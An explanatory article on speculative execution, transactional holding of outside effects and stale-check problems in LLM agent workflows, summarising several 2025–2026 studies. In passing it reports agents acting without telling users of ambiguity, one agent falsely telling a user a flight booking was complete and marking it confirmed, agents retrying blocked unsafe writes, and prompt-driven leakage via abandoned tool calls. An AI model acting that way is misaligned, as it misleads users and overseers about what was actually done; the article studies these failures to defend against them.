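The action threshold depends heavily on how reliably the agent can undo a mistake. For the valuable package, with a benefit of 9 and a harm of 91, the threshold was 91%. If the agent could always undo a mistake, leaving a harm of only 1, the threshold would fall to 10%. If the undo failed one time in three, the average harm would be 31 and the threshold about 78%. Six attempts are too few to estimate the real failure rate, but an agent that assumes an untested undo will always work could take far too much risk.

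Being able to undo an action may also make agents less careful. In *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents requests such as cancelling a flight reservation for Sophia Silva. The search results showed one reservation but a count of two matches. Under the researchers' standard, an agent that cancels without establishing which reservation the user meant must tell the user about the doubt while the cancellation can still be reversed.

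When the researchers made such actions reversible for 13 agents, those that had held back acted more often. Twelve of the 13 acted at least sometimes, and 11 of those 12 told the user about the doubt in at most half of the runs in which they acted. A user who wasn't told would have no reason to undo the action before the option expired. All 13 agents were older models. The newest Claude and GPT models looked up the second reservation and did not act when the action was irreversible, but the researchers did not test whether being able to undo it would make them less cautious.

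## Working ahead while a check is still running

While a check is running, an agent can start later work that it can discard without consequences. It keeps the work if the check succeeds and discards it otherwise. Engineers call this speculative execution. The term covers both guessing a result before it arrives and using a result that has arrived but hasn't been checked.

Suppose a customer asks a shop's agent to return a pair of shoes. The order database takes five seconds to reply. While it waits, the agent could guess that the customer bought the shoes recently enough to return them, and look up the nearest drop-off point. After the reply, the agent calculates the refund, and a second model spends twenty seconds checking the calculation. Meanwhile, the agent could draft a letter with the unchecked amount.

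### Origins in processors and language models

Processors have run ahead on guesses for decades, because the next instruction often depends on a calculation that hasn't finished.

Language models use a similar method called speculative decoding. A small, fast model drafts the next few tokens, and a large model checks them all in a single pass. The large model keeps the draft up to the first token it rejects and continues from there. A bad draft wastes some computation but doesn't change the final text.

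*Speculative Actions* (Ye, Ahuja and colleagues, 2026) extended both ideas to whole agents. It also cites an early example of continuing before a check finishes, a 2008 system that let a program keep running while security checks ran.

### Guessing one step ahead

Ye and colleagues pair a slow actor with a fast guesser. The actor is whatever produces the real result, such as a strong model, an outside service or a person. The guesser is a smaller model, or the same model with less time to think. Each step works like this:

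1. The agent sends its request to the actor.
2. While the actor works, the guesser predicts one or more possible results.
3. For each prediction, the agent works out what it would request next and sends that request in advance.
4. When the real result arrives, the agent works out which request it actually needs next.
5. If it has already sent that request, it keeps the reply. Otherwise it discards the advance work and sends the right request.

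An inaccurate guess can still help, because the agent compares the request it made using the guess with the one it would make using the real answer. If the guesser predicts that the customer bought the shoes nine days ago and the real answer is eleven, the agent will look up the same drop-off point either way.

For a long task, the time compares with that of an agent that never guesses as follows:

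time with guessing / time without guessing = 1 − [p / (1 + p)] × [a / (a + b)]

Here p is the probability that a guess leads to the right next request, and a and b are the speeds of the guesser and the actor, in results per minute. A successful guess saves, on average, a / (a + b) of a step's time. If the guesser is four times as fast as the actor, that is 80%.

The factor p / (1 + p) is the share of steps that a guess speeds up. It is smaller than p because the agent makes no new guess during a step it launched in advance, so two steps in a row can't both benefit. If half the guesses succeed, they speed up one step in three. The agent then saves a third of 80%, or about 27%, and a ten-minute task takes about seven minutes and twenty seconds.

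For the same reason, guessing one step ahead can cut the total time by at most 50%. Even an instant guesser that is always right can speed up only every other step.

The agent also uses computation on work it discards. In the example above, Ye and colleagues' formula implies that the agent uses about 40% more computation for the 27% saving.

One experiment measured the time saved by working ahead in chess games between two copies of GPT-5. While one player thought about its move, another copy of GPT-5 with a low reasoning setting made guesses at the move, and the other player began working on a reply to each.

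| Guesses per move | Moves guessed correctly | Time saved |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31.3% | 11.8% |
| 2 | 41.3% | 15.0% |
| 3 | 54.7% | 19.5% |

Extra guesses helped less than the first one. If each guess had an independent 31.3% chance of being right, three would have covered 68% of moves, but a model's second and third choices are usually less likely to be right than its first.

With 54.7% of moves guessed correctly, the formula gives a maximum time saving of 35%, well above the measured 19.5%. The guesser took time to produce each guess, and a correct guess saved little time when the reply was obvious anyway. The averages come from only five runs of 30 steps each, and delays at the model provider varied between runs.

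Ye and colleagues also tried dropping any guess that a predictor gave a 50% or lower chance of being right. This used fewer extra tokens than always making one, two or three guesses, and saved more time than always making one or two.

In a simulated shop, the guessers correctly predicted 22% to 38% of the tool calls that a customer's next message would require. A fast model can make a prediction in two or three seconds, while the customer may spend thirty seconds typing. On questions that required several Wikipedia searches, up to 46% of the predicted searches were right when the guesser had three tries. The researchers counted a search as wrong if it used a synonym or a different word order. They reported only prediction accuracy for these two settings, so chess is their only direct evidence of how much time guessing saves.

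### Looking further ahead

An agent can avoid the 50% limit by basing each new guess on the previous one until the real results catch up. Ye and colleagues calculate that this saves p × (1 − the guesser's time / the actor's time), where p is the chance that a guess is right. With a guesser that is four times as fast as the actor and right half the time, the saving rises from about 27% to 37.5%.

*SpecHop* (Saberi, Rezaei and Feizi, 2026) applied this to agents that answer questions through a series of searches. The agent uses a fast model or a store of earlier results to predict what each search will return, and continues from that prediction while the real search runs. If the real result contradicts the prediction, the agent discards all the work that was based on the prediction. This cut waiting time by up to 40% in some tests without reducing accuracy.

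Guessing ahead is harder when an agent works at a computer's command line. *AOSpec* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1,921 recorded runs on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. A guesser predicted the next action correctly 20.9% of the time, three actions in a row 2.4% of the time, and five in a row 1.2% of the time.

Most of the correct guesses would also have saved very little time. Calls that lasted at least a second made up 17% of the total but took 97% of the time spent on tools. A guesser that got only the shorter calls right would be right 83% of the time but save 3% of that tool time. When Chen and colleagues applied the one-step method from *Speculative Actions* to recorded runs, the median time fell only from 229 seconds to 226.

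Their own system also looks for slow calls the agent is likely to make later, such as training a model, and starts them early in an isolated copy of the agent's files, without having to predict the steps in between. If the agent later makes exactly the same call while its files are in the same state, the system uses the result. The system also guesses the results of calls that are still running. Together these methods cut the median time to 204 seconds, and the 99th percentile from 7,780 seconds to 4,449.

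An agent that works ahead should therefore start with the calls that take longest, even if it can predict the short ones more reliably.

### Using a result before checking it

*Sherlock* (Ro, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) studied the other practice. Its system runs workflows in which one model splits a task into steps and other models carry them out, passing their results along. Checkers review some of the results. A checker may be a larger model that criticizes the answer, a group of models that debate it, or a judge that compares several answers. Some checkers only ask the same model to criticize itself, which isn't verification in the strict sense.

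In the worst cases, adding one of these checks to a single output increased the time by 28.9 times and the price by 53.2 times. A workflow that checks every step would add time and expense at each one.

To find out which steps most need checking, Ro and colleagues introduced errors into more than 100 workflows. They changed a step's instructions, removed information it needed or replaced its output, then measured how much worse the final answer became. Errors in the last step did the most damage because no later step could correct them. Errors in the first step did the second most damage, since a misread instruction can affect everything that follows. Among the steps in between, those that combined the most inputs were the most vulnerable. Sherlock checks steps in that order until its budget runs out.

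While a check runs, Sherlock carries on with the steps that depend on the unchecked result. It runs only as many as it can finish before the check ends. It estimates the expected waste as

expected waste = (1 − match rate) × cost of the steps run ahead

The match rate is the probability that the checker's answer will agree with the original. If Sherlock also checks the steps it runs ahead of time, it counts the cost of those checks.

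Suppose checking the refund calculation takes 20 seconds, and the next three steps take 6, 8 and 10 seconds. The agent can finish the first two in 14 seconds, but all three would take 24, so it runs two steps ahead. They cost 2 cents and 3 cents. If the match rate is 80%, the expected waste is 0.2 × 5, or 1 cent. In return, the agent can start the third step 14 seconds sooner 80% of the time than if it had waited, which saves an average of 11.2 seconds.

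If the match rate were only 10%, the expected waste would be 4.5 cents and the average saving 1.4 seconds, so the agent might as well wait. Match rates were commonly above 60% to 80% for following instructions, programming and mathematics, but some checkers changed nearly nine in ten answers on tasks that used tools. An agent should therefore measure the match rate for each kind of task and checker.

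Sherlock's answers were on average 18.3% more accurate than those of workflows with no checks. The checks produced that gain, and working ahead while they ran reduced the time they added. The table compares Sherlock with a version that waits for each check to finish.

| Benchmark | Kind of task | Reduction in time to finish the last step | Reduction in time to finish the last check |
|---|---|---|---|
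| CoTCollection | Following instructions | 51.4% | 21.9% |
| OMEGA | Mathematics | 53.4% | 30.6% |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming | 62.9% | 48.7% |

The last column matters more for an agent that needs a verified answer, since a check could still overturn the last step's result. Part of the gap is probably because no work follows the last step, so its check has nothing to overlap with. The savings were also uneven, and at the 99th percentile, OMEGA tasks finished their checks only 5.5% sooner.

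Ro and colleagues used small models. An 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 did the main work, and the largest checker was a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3. A stronger model would probably make fewer mistakes, which would reduce both the benefit of checking and the amount of discarded work. The compute a check takes relative to the main work would also change if the worker and the checker were closer in size.

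### When working ahead changes the outcome

Researchers call a method lossless if the agent ends up with the same result it would have reached by waiting, whether or not that result is correct. If the checker would have replaced a right answer with a wrong one, an agent using a lossless method also ends up with the wrong one.

Checkers do make such mistakes. In one of Ro and colleagues' tests, a small model got 65.8% of tool tasks right without any check. Accuracy fell to 39.7% when a judge model combined several of the small model's answers into a new one, but rose to 71.4% when the same judge picked one of the existing answers.

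A method also stops being lossless if a wrong guess has effects outside the agent. *SPECMEM* (Song, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) simulated streams of 400 tool calls. About 45% of the calls were to tools with irreversible effects, such as transferring money. Each guess repeated the user's last call to the same tool, so it was wrong whenever the user wanted a different target.

| Rule for running a guessed call early | Wrong irreversible actions | Calls run early without irreversible harm |
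|---|---|---|
| Run every guess | 124 | 255 |
| Run irreversible calls only if confidence is high | 40 | 244 |
| Never run irreversible calls early | 0 | 214 |

The zero follows directly from the rule, so the more useful finding is that the rule delayed few correct calls. About 41 per stream had to wait for confirmation, while the other 214 still ran early. Confidence was a poor substitute because it measured how closely the user's new request resembled an old one. In tests with real model outputs, some wrong guesses had a similarity score of 0.9995 out of 1.

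Sherlock's waste formula doesn't account for this danger because it includes only the price of computation. *Cost-Aware Speculative Execution for LLM-Agent Workflows* (2026) uses a similar formula, but only after excluding any step whose outside effects the system can't discard, overwrite or hold back.

Researchers disagree about one apparent exception, calls that have no further effect when repeated. Ye and colleagues count these as safe to run early. Song and colleagues object that deleting a file twice has the same result as deleting it once, but if the agent guessed the wrong file, that file is still gone. Such a call is safe to run early only if the correct call would overwrite what the wrong one did.

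Some commercial software, such as OpenAI's toolkit for building agents, works ahead by default. When a developer adds a check on the user's request, the agent starts work while the check runs, unless the developer changes a setting. OpenAI warns that the agent may already have used tools by the time the check fails. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* recommends waiting for the check if starting the agent would be too costly or risky. An agent that can issue refunds should wait, or at least hold back the refund until the check passes.

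The system must also decide whether a guessed result is close enough to the real one to keep the work based on it. Chen and colleagues require the two to match character for character. This is safe but can discard good work, for example when the results differ only in a randomly assigned identification number. Saberi and colleagues allow different wording if the information is equivalent, which lets the agent keep more work but makes the guarantee depend on the checker's judgement.

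Other systems relax the test further. In *Trajectory-Level Speculation with Semantic Verification for Tool-Using Agents* (2026), a weak model runs ahead through searches and stops before changing anything. A stronger model then judges whether the progress is valid, and can accept steps it would not have taken itself. In *Speculative Macro Commit for Faster Tool-Using Agents* (2026), a small model tries out a series of actions in an isolated copy. If the main model's next action matches the first in the series, the system can accept the rest as well. On a set of telecom tasks, agents using this system were 18.59% faster than agents working step by step and had the same overall accuracy, though individual tasks may have ended differently.

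This problem arises in Sherlock when a checker rewrites an answer. Sherlock can measure how much the wording of the two versions overlaps to decide quickly whether the meaning has changed. Ro and colleagues tested five such measures by how often each gave a higher score to a pair of equivalent answers than to a pair that differed in substance. Random guessing would succeed 50% of the time.

The best measure succeeded 83% of the time on instruction-following tasks and 88% on tool use. For code, all five measures scored between 50% and 58%. For mathematics, none beat 50% and four scored between 23% and 35%, which means answers with different meanings usually looked more alike than equivalent ones. This can happen because a single digit may change a solution's meaning, and two correct solutions may share few words. Sherlock therefore discards the later work whenever a checker revises code or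 mathematics. It still uses the wording test for other tasks, where it will sometimes keep work it should have discarded.

Speed can occasionally justify giving up the guarantee. Ye and colleagues had a fast model adjust a setting on a running computer every second, while a slower model took 10 to 15 seconds to choose a better value. Each new choice replaced the last one. After the researchers deliberately chose a bad setting, the computer's response time over the next 20 seconds averaged 38 milliseconds with both models and 54 milliseconds with the slow model alone. The effects of the fast model's temporary settings could not be undone, but leaving the bad setting in place would have been worse.

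### Traces of discarded work

Discarded work may reveal information to other people even if it doesn't change the final result. Processor designers learned this in 2018 from an attack called Spectre. An attacker trains the processor's predictor to make a wrong guess, and the processor briefly runs instructions it should not have run. The processor discards the results, but the instructions leave traces in its cache, a small store of recently used data. The attacker can measure those traces to recover secret information.

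*Speculate with Memory* (2026) lets an agent work ahead only with model calls, read-only queries and page loads, so that a wrong guess can't change anything. But a query still leaves a trace, because the company that receives it can read it and keep a copy even if the agent never uses the answer.

*Ghost Tool Calls* (Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks about the penalty for ending a lease early. An agent working ahead might search for eviction law and interest rates on personal loans. The user never mentioned eviction or debt, but the search provider would then have reason to suspect both. In the paper's tests, agents abandoned more than 80% of the calls they made in advance.

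The researchers gave another model a record of the calls an outside provider would see and asked it to identify the sensitive subject behind each task. In 30 tasks with fixed plans, the model succeeded 44% of the time when the agent made only the calls it needed and 97% when the agent also worked ahead. Neither limiting the agent to read-only tools nor deleting sensitive details afterwards made a difference. Replacing revealing search terms with general ones before sending them reduced the rate to 53%. In a separate test with 30 tasks, working ahead raised the rate from 6.7% to 25.6%, so the size of the leak depends heavily on the tasks.

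The time saved may not justify this loss of privacy. Working ahead reduced the median time by 5.4% with a single search tool and by 12.3% with several tools running at once.

Attackers may also be able to cause such leaks. Sethumadhavan points out on Computer Architecture Today that a malicious prompt can steer an agent into work that it later abandons, much as a Spectre attack steers a processor. An agent may run ahead for seconds or minutes rather than a processor's nanoseconds, so information has far more time to spread to places where the user can't see or delete it.

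He doubts that companies will deal with these hidden traces without outside pressure. Users complain about corrupted files but rarely notice a leaked query, and each company can argue that another should fix the problem. Chip makers still haven't fully eliminated leaks like Spectre, partly because the known solutions make processors slower and more complex.

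## Holding back outside effects and re-checking before release

An agent that starts work before a check is complete must not release the results, such as the refund letter in the shoe return, until the check passes. Engineers who design computers to recover from crashes worked out the rule for this decades ago.

### The output-commit rule

Such a computer saves its state from time to time. After a crash, it returns to a saved state and repeats the lost work. If one program in the system returns to a point before it sent a message, the program that received the message goes back too. Effects outside the system can't be rolled back this way. For example, Elnozahy, Alvisi and colleagues (2002) point out in *A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems* that a printed character can't be undone. The system should therefore release nothing to the outside that depends on state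 it may still have to roll back. Engineers call this the output commit problem.

In the 1980s patent *Optimistic recovery in a distributed processing system*, a message may leave the system only after the system has stored a permanent record of every earlier message that contributed to it. Unrelated work doesn't have to be finished first.

An agent may have to roll back because a premise is false, even if nothing has crashed, so the equivalent test is whether it has verified every premise behind the message. The refund letter has to wait because it depends on the calculation. The agent can send the address of the nearest drop-off point as soon as it knows that the customer is allowed to return the shoes.

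### Working while the output waits

The rule delays output, but the agent can keep working. *Rethink the Sync* (Nightingale, Veeraraghavan and colleagues, 2006) showed how a program can do this when saving a file. Usually, a program could either wait until the data was on the disk, which was slow, or continue at once and risk losing the data. If it continued, a user might read "saved" on the screen just before a power cut erased the file.

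Their method, external synchrony, lets the program continue at once but holds back anything it sends to the screen or the network:

1. When the program saves a file, the operating system marks the program as dependent on that save.
2. If the program passes information to another program, the second program gets the same mark.
3. The operating system stores any output from a marked program instead of releasing it.
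4. Once the data is on the disk, the operating system removes the mark and releases the output.

If the operating system can't track where a program's information is going, it pauses the program until the save finishes. To an outside observer, the computer behaves as if it had waited for every save.

In a test with thousands of small files, this system performed within 7% of one that never waited. A system that waited for each save to be safe from a power cut was more than 100 times slower.

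The operating system normally writes data to disk in batches, up to five seconds apart, but it writes immediately if output is being held until the data is on disk. Similarly, an agent with several checks to run could start with the ones that are holding up an email.

Disk writes rarely fail, so Nightingale and colleagues never had to undo a program's work. An agent's checks fail more often, so the agent needs a way to discard work as well as hold back output.

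### Cordon

*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) combines holding back outside effects with re-checking before release, and applies them to a whole agent task. In its example, an agent investigating a system failure reads logs that happen to contain a secret key, summarizes them, writes a note about the repair and prepares a Slack message to colleagues. Each step is reasonable by itself, but together they could send the key to people who shouldn't have it.

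Cordon treats the task as one transaction. When the agent edits or deletes a file, Cordon changes a private copy instead of the real file. The agent reads from the copy, so it can build on its own changes. Messages and other outside actions go into an outbox. Cordon also records which earlier results the agent used to produce each new one, so it can trace the Slack message back to the logs even if the summary doesn't quote the key exactly.

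At the end, Cordon checks the file changes, the waiting messages and the agent's permissions together. If they pass, it applies the changes to the real files and releases the messages. Otherwise it drops both. If a crash interrupts the release, Cordon doesn't resend a message unless it has evidence that the first attempt failed.

The researchers tested Cordon on 45 workflows that each led to a harmful effect, such as leaking a secret or deleting many files.

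| Protection | Stopped before taking effect | Detected only afterwards | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 45 |
| Methods based on existing defences | 14 | 5 | 26 |
| Cordon | 45 | 0 | 0 |

The existing defences mostly examined one prompt, command or message at a time. In one workflow, a routine-looking helper command added a line to a file that controls remote access to the computer. Cordon ran the command on its private copy, found the change and blocked it.

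The perfect score is weaker evidence than it looks because the researchers designed the workflows themselves, and the rules Cordon enforces also defined what counted as a violation. The test shows that Cordon can enforce its rules across several steps, but not that those rules cover most of the harm an agent might do.

Cordon did not appear to interfere with ordinary work. On simulated customer service tasks, the agent succeeded 90.0% of the time with Cordon and 87.5% without it. On command-line tasks, the agent succeeded every time with or without Cordon.

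The effect on speed depended on how long people took to approve actions. In the 45 risky workflows, the average task took 25.6 seconds without Cordon and 31.4 seconds with Cordon when a person approved everything. Not counting the wait for approval, tasks were about a quarter faster with Cordon. Chen and colleagues attribute this speedup to cutting off long unsafe runs, so ordinary tasks may not speed up as much.

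Discarding failed work took a median of 4.17 milliseconds, and the agent could continue afterwards in all 15 trials. Resetting the files with Git and deleting leftovers worked in only 12, because Git didn't restore changed file permissions.

Cordon can't hold back an effect that bypasses it, such as a message from a plugin with its own network connection. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *MemTX* that Cordon also leaves the agent's memory outside the transaction. Its checks cover policy and permission, so it would release a refund letter with the wrong amount unless the developer added a check of the calculation.

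### When the agent needs the real reply

The main objection to holding back every outside effect is that some tasks can't continue without a reply from outside. An agent planning a trip needs to know whether the hotel has accepted the booking, and it may need the confirmation number for an email to the traveller. The hotel can't provide either while the booking request is still in an outbox.

*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) treats bookings and emails differently. The system makes the flight, hotel and car reservations immediately, because it can cancel them later, and gives the agent the real confirmations. It holds the email and tells the agent it is queued. If the flight booking fails, the system cancels the other reservations and discards the email.

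In 500 trials where something went wrong before the final release, Atomix sent none of the emails it should have withheld. In 500 matching trials where nothing went wrong, it sent all 500 emails. A system that acted at once and tried to offset mistakes afterwards sent 400 of the 500 unwanted emails.

This approach works only if the developer correctly identifies which actions can be undone. When the researchers deliberately misclassified the emails, 300 of the 500 unwanted ones were sent. The hotel also learns about the booking before the rest of the trip is certain, and it may charge a cancellation fee.

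If a task has two irreversible effects, the system may release one and then find that the other fails. Mohammadi and colleagues' system can limit retries and record what happened, but it can't guarantee that both effects happen or neither does. The outside services would have to support that guarantee themselves.

The agent also needs to know that a queued email hasn't been sent. Otherwise, it may tell the traveller to look for a message that the system later discards. This would be another case of assuming that the last step succeeded.

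Some irreversible actions, such as emailing a supplier to ask for a price, are useful only for the reply. The agent can't hold the email until the end of the task, because it needs the reply to finish. Instead, it can split the task into two transactions. It verifies everything the email depends on and sends the email, then starts the second transaction when the supplier answers. A price request usually depends on fewer premises than an order does, so the agent can send it while still checking the order's other premises.

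### The gap between check and use

The longer an agent holds back an action, the more time the facts it depends on have to change. Suppose an agent confirms at 2:00 that a customer hasn't received a refund, and a manager approves the payment at 2:20. If a colleague issued the refund by phone at 2:10, the agent's check was correct when made but is now out of date, and releasing the payment would refund the customer twice.

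Security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. *Mind the Gap* (2025) describes how it arises when an agent reads something in one tool call and assumes in the next that nothing has changed. According to *Atomicity for Agents* (2026), agents that use web browsers are especially vulnerable because the page keeps changing while the model decides where to click. The browser also has no single operation that both checks the page and acts on it.

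Checking again just before acting shortens the gap between checking and acting but doesn't close it. Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) measured the effect in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, using a PostgreSQL database that several programs were changing. When the researchers timed a change to fall between the check and the write, 45.5% of writes were unsafe, the same as with no check. When changes arrived at random times, at most 0.2% of writes were unsafe with a last-moment check. Without one, the rate reached 66.0% in one of the busiest tests.

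A last-moment check is therefore good protection against accidents. It is much weaker against an attacker who can choose when to make the change.

### Optimistic concurrency control

A program can close the gap with a lock, which stops anyone else from changing a record until the program is done with it. Locks work well for operations that take milliseconds, but an agent may think for several minutes or wait an hour for approval, and anyone else who needed to change the record would have to wait too.

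Kung and Robinson (1981), in *On Optimistic Methods for Concurrency Control*, proposed letting programs work without locks and looking for conflicts at the end. Each transaction has up to three phases:

- **Read:** the program reads whatever it needs and makes its changes on private copies.
- **Validation:** the database compares the records the program read with those that other transactions have changed since it began.
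- **Write:** if the two lists don't overlap, the database makes the private copies official. If they do overlap, it discards them and the program starts again.

In the simplest version, validation and writing happen as one uninterrupted operation, so no other transaction can change a record between them.

The method is efficient when conflicts are rare. If two programs each pick one of 1,000 records at random, they would need a lock only about once in 1,000 transactions. But conflicts are more likely when an agent reads many records and takes a long time. If it relies on 20 records and each has a 1% chance of changing while it works, there is an 18% chance that at least one will change.

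A slow transaction could fail repeatedly. Kung and Robinson suggest locking the whole database until it finishes, but few companies would allow that while waiting for a model. An agent that keeps failing could instead do as much of the work as possible in advance, so that only a short final step depends on the records that change often.

Kung and Robinson also require validation before a program returns the answer to a query, even if the program has changed nothing. The same reasoning applies to an agent's answers. If an agent tells a customer that an item is in stock, the customer may act on it, so the agent should check that the information is still current before it replies.

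### Harmless changes and harmful ones

Kung and Robinson's test rejects a transaction if anything it read has changed, even if the change doesn't matter. Zheng and colleagues built a test called ShiftGuard to measure how much useful work agents lose this way.

In one of their examples, an agent tries to promote a snapshot, which means making a saved copy of some data the official one. The snapshot has passed validation, nobody has promoted it yet, and policy allows the promotion. Its record is at version 17, and the number goes up whenever the record changes. Before the agent's write takes effect, another program makes one of three changes.

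| Change | Block after any change in the system | Block if the record's version has changed | Block if a safety condition is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| The snapshot fails validation, and the record moves to version 18 | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| Someone updates an audit field, and the record moves to version 18 | Blocked | Blocked | Allowed |
| Someone adds a monitoring note elsewhere, and the record stays at version 17 | Blocked | Allowed | Allowed |

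Only the failed validation makes the promotion unsafe. All three methods block the promotion when validation fails, but only checking the safety conditions allows it after both harmless changes.

ShiftGuard covers sixteen operations of this kind, including restarting failed jobs, deleting unused files and granting access. Three small models, Qwen3-4B, Phi-4-mini and Gemma4-8B, proposed 3,456 actions. The researchers then applied each proposal under different checks, so that all the checks were tested on the same proposals.

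Two of the models always proposed an action. When the software carried out their proposals without a check, 41.7% were unsafe. Phi-4-mini sometimes declined, which brought the average for all three down to 39.3%. These rates depend on how many harmful changes the researchers included, so they don't show how often agents meet such changes in real use.

The researchers then ran the sixteen operations on PostgreSQL, using scripted actions instead of a model's proposals. The table's middle column covers only the 1,600 cases where the change was harmless, and the other two columns cover all 3,520 attempts.

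| Method | Unsafe writes | Harmless changes that led to a block | Tasks safely completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 45.5% | 0% | 54.5% |
| Any change in the system | 0% | 100% | 29.0% |
| Version of the record | 0% | 80% | 38.1% |
| Safety conditions | 0% | 0% | 74.4% |

The last column counts a task as complete if another program had already done it, which is how checking the conditions could complete more tasks than writing without a check.

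The 80% also depends on the test's design, because four in five of the harmless changes affected the record's version. A version check would do better on records that people rarely edit for unimportant reasons. In a separate test with sixteen programs making changes at random times, the check blocked 4.8% of attempts unnecessarily when 10% of the changes were harmless, and 45.5% when 70% were.

The software checks the safety conditions in the same command that makes the change, so the conditions can't change between the two steps. The command promotes the snapshot only if it has passed validation, nobody has already promoted it and policy allows it. PostgreSQL runs the command as one operation, which took a median of 0.19 milliseconds. A model call takes far longer, so leaving out the check would save little time.

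### Conditions that nobody listed

Zheng and colleagues also tested five hazards that the listed safety conditions didn't cover. In one, an approval expired after the agent read it. In another, a new job began using a file that the agent was about to delete. Checking the listed conditions caught none of the five hazards in any trial.

The cruder methods did better here. Checking the record's version blocked three of the five hazards, because those three changed the record. It missed the other two, which changed a different table. A developer who knows an operation well can list its conditions and avoid needless blocks. For an unfamiliar operation, or one where a mistake would be very damaging, a version check is safer even though it stops more legitimate work. Software can also use both checks and send the action to a person if only the version check fails.

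Adding the missing condition may not be enough. When the database checked whether anything was using the file, it blocked the deletion if the other program had already recorded its use. If the deletion and the recording overlapped, the database still deleted the file in all 100 trials, because the check could not detect a change that the other program hadn't yet committed. The problem disappeared only when both programs had to take the same lock first, so the developer had to change the other program as well as the agent's command.

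A similar gap appears when permission is recorded in a separate system. When the software checked permission there before writing to the database, 9.1% of writes were unsafe, because someone could withdraw permission between the two steps.

### Version numbers copied by the model

A version check can also fail if the model supplies the version number. Suppose the agent reads version 17 of the snapshot's record but writes 18 in its proposal by mistake. If the snapshot then fails validation, the record moves to version 18. The numbers now match, so the database promotes the failed snapshot.

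When the models supplied the version numbers, the version check allowed unsafe writes in 4.9% of decisions. Nearly all of these came from Phi-4-mini, which in 43.7% of its proposals wrote a different number from the one it had read. When the software running the agent recorded the number itself, no unsafe writes got through. Developers can easily make this change, and they then no longer have to rely on the model to copy the number correctly.

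### Confidence and repeated attempts

The models' stated confidence could not replace a check. Zheng and colleagues measured how well this confidence separated safe proposals from unsafe ones, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The three models scored between 0.41 and 0.57, and 87% of the proposals were in the highest of ten confidence bands. Two larger models, Gemma4-31B and Qwen3.5-27B, scored 0.49 and 0.53.

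A stronger model would probably not do much better, since no model can report a change it could not have observed. An agent can be right to trust what it read at 2:00 and still miss a change made at 2:10.

After a block, an agent may try again. The researchers tested this with four small models in cases where every retry would be unsafe, and varied what they told the models.

| What the model received after the block | Share that tried again |
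|---|---|
| Notice that the version had changed, with a possibly outdated copy of the record | 48.2% |
| The same notice, with the current record | 26.6% |
| Notice that a safety condition had failed, with the current record | 5.2% |
| The specific condition that had failed and its current value | 1.6% |

A useful error message prevents many pointless attempts. The software still has to check each new attempt, because even the most specific message didn't prevent all the pointless ones.

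### Effects that can't carry a condition

Many outside services can't test a condition as they act. An email provider, for example, can't send a message only if a refund is still unpaid. The agent's software can re-check the premises immediately before it releases the message, which leaves less time for them to change.

For a payment, the company can often do better by updating its own database first. The software changes the refund's status to "in progress" only if it is still "unpaid", and contacts the payment service only if that change succeeds. A colleague who tries to issue the same refund by phone will then see that it is already in progress. This works only if everyone who can issue refunds uses the same record and the software leaves the refund "in progress" until it has confirmed whether the payment went through.

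## Marking unverified output for the agents that use it next

Holding back an email stops outsiders from acting on unverified information, but other agents may still read that information in a shared file, a memory store or a hand-off note. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes an agent booking flights through a website. The agent clicked through to a page and did not capture its contents, but wrote that it could see the reservation details. It then added two flights to a Google Calendar with the status "confirmed" and told the user that the booking was complete. Another agent reading the calendar could not tell that the booking had never been verified.

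### Dirty reads and isolation levels

Databases have a similar problem, called a dirty read, when one program reads what another has written but not yet committed. In the bank example, suppose a loan program reads Bob's balance after the $100 credit but before the commit, and approves a loan based on it. If the payment then rolls back, the loan depends on money that Bob never had.

The 1992 SQL standard lets developers choose among four isolation levels, which are rules about who may see provisional or changing data. *A Critique of ANSI SQL Isolation Levels* (Berenson, Bernstein and colleagues, 1995) summarizes what can go wrong at each level.

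| Isolation level | Reading uncommitted data | Getting a different value on a second reading | Finding extra records when repeating a search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read uncommitted | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| Read committed | Prevented | Possible | Possible |
| Repeatable read | Prevented | Prevented | Possible |
| Serializable | Prevented | Prevented | Prevented |

At the highest level, the standard also requires transactions to produce the same outcome as if they had run one at a time. Preventing the three problems in the table does not guarantee that.

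Developers choose lower isolation levels so that more transactions can run at once, but the choice can also affect programs at higher levels. If the loan program reads Bob's provisional balance and commits an approval based on it, a program that reads only committed data can still read that approval. Similarly, an agent that reads only finished notes can pick up an error if the agents that wrote them relied on drafts.

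Berenson and colleagues also found that the standard's definition of a dirty read was ambiguous. It could cover every read of uncommitted data, or only those where the first program later rolls back. They argue for the broader definition, which is also the only one a program can apply when it reads the data, because nobody yet knows whether a rollback will follow. For the same reason, an agent should treat an unverified note with caution even if the note later proves correct.

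A system can show agents each other's notes before every check finishes, with a label on each note that limits what they may do with it. Hiding the notes until then would prevent harmless preparation, such as drafting a letter.

### What a label should carry

Suppose a support agent looks up order 841 and notes that the customer is eligible for a refund. A second agent, which will issue the payment, needs more than a one-word status like those on hospital test results.

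| Field | Example | How the next agent uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Unverified | To decide whether it may pay or only prepare |
| Source | Reply from the order-lookup tool | To choose a different source for the check |
| Time | Read at 2:00 p.m. | To see whether later information replaces it |
| Derived from | The purchase date and the returns policy | To find the note again if either proves wrong |
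| Pending check | The billing team will reply by 3:00 p.m. | To avoid starting the same check twice |
| Expiry | Check again after 6:00 p.m. | To stop relying on it once it is too old |

A confidence score cannot replace these fields. The support agent might give a score of 0.6 because the customer has two similar orders, or because it doesn't understand the returns policy. The next agent should ask the customer in the first case and read the policy in the second, but it can't tell from the score which case it is in. *LProp* (2026) similarly argues that passing on only a score omits the alternatives a later agent would need to revise the conclusion. However, describing every alternative gives each later agent more text to process.

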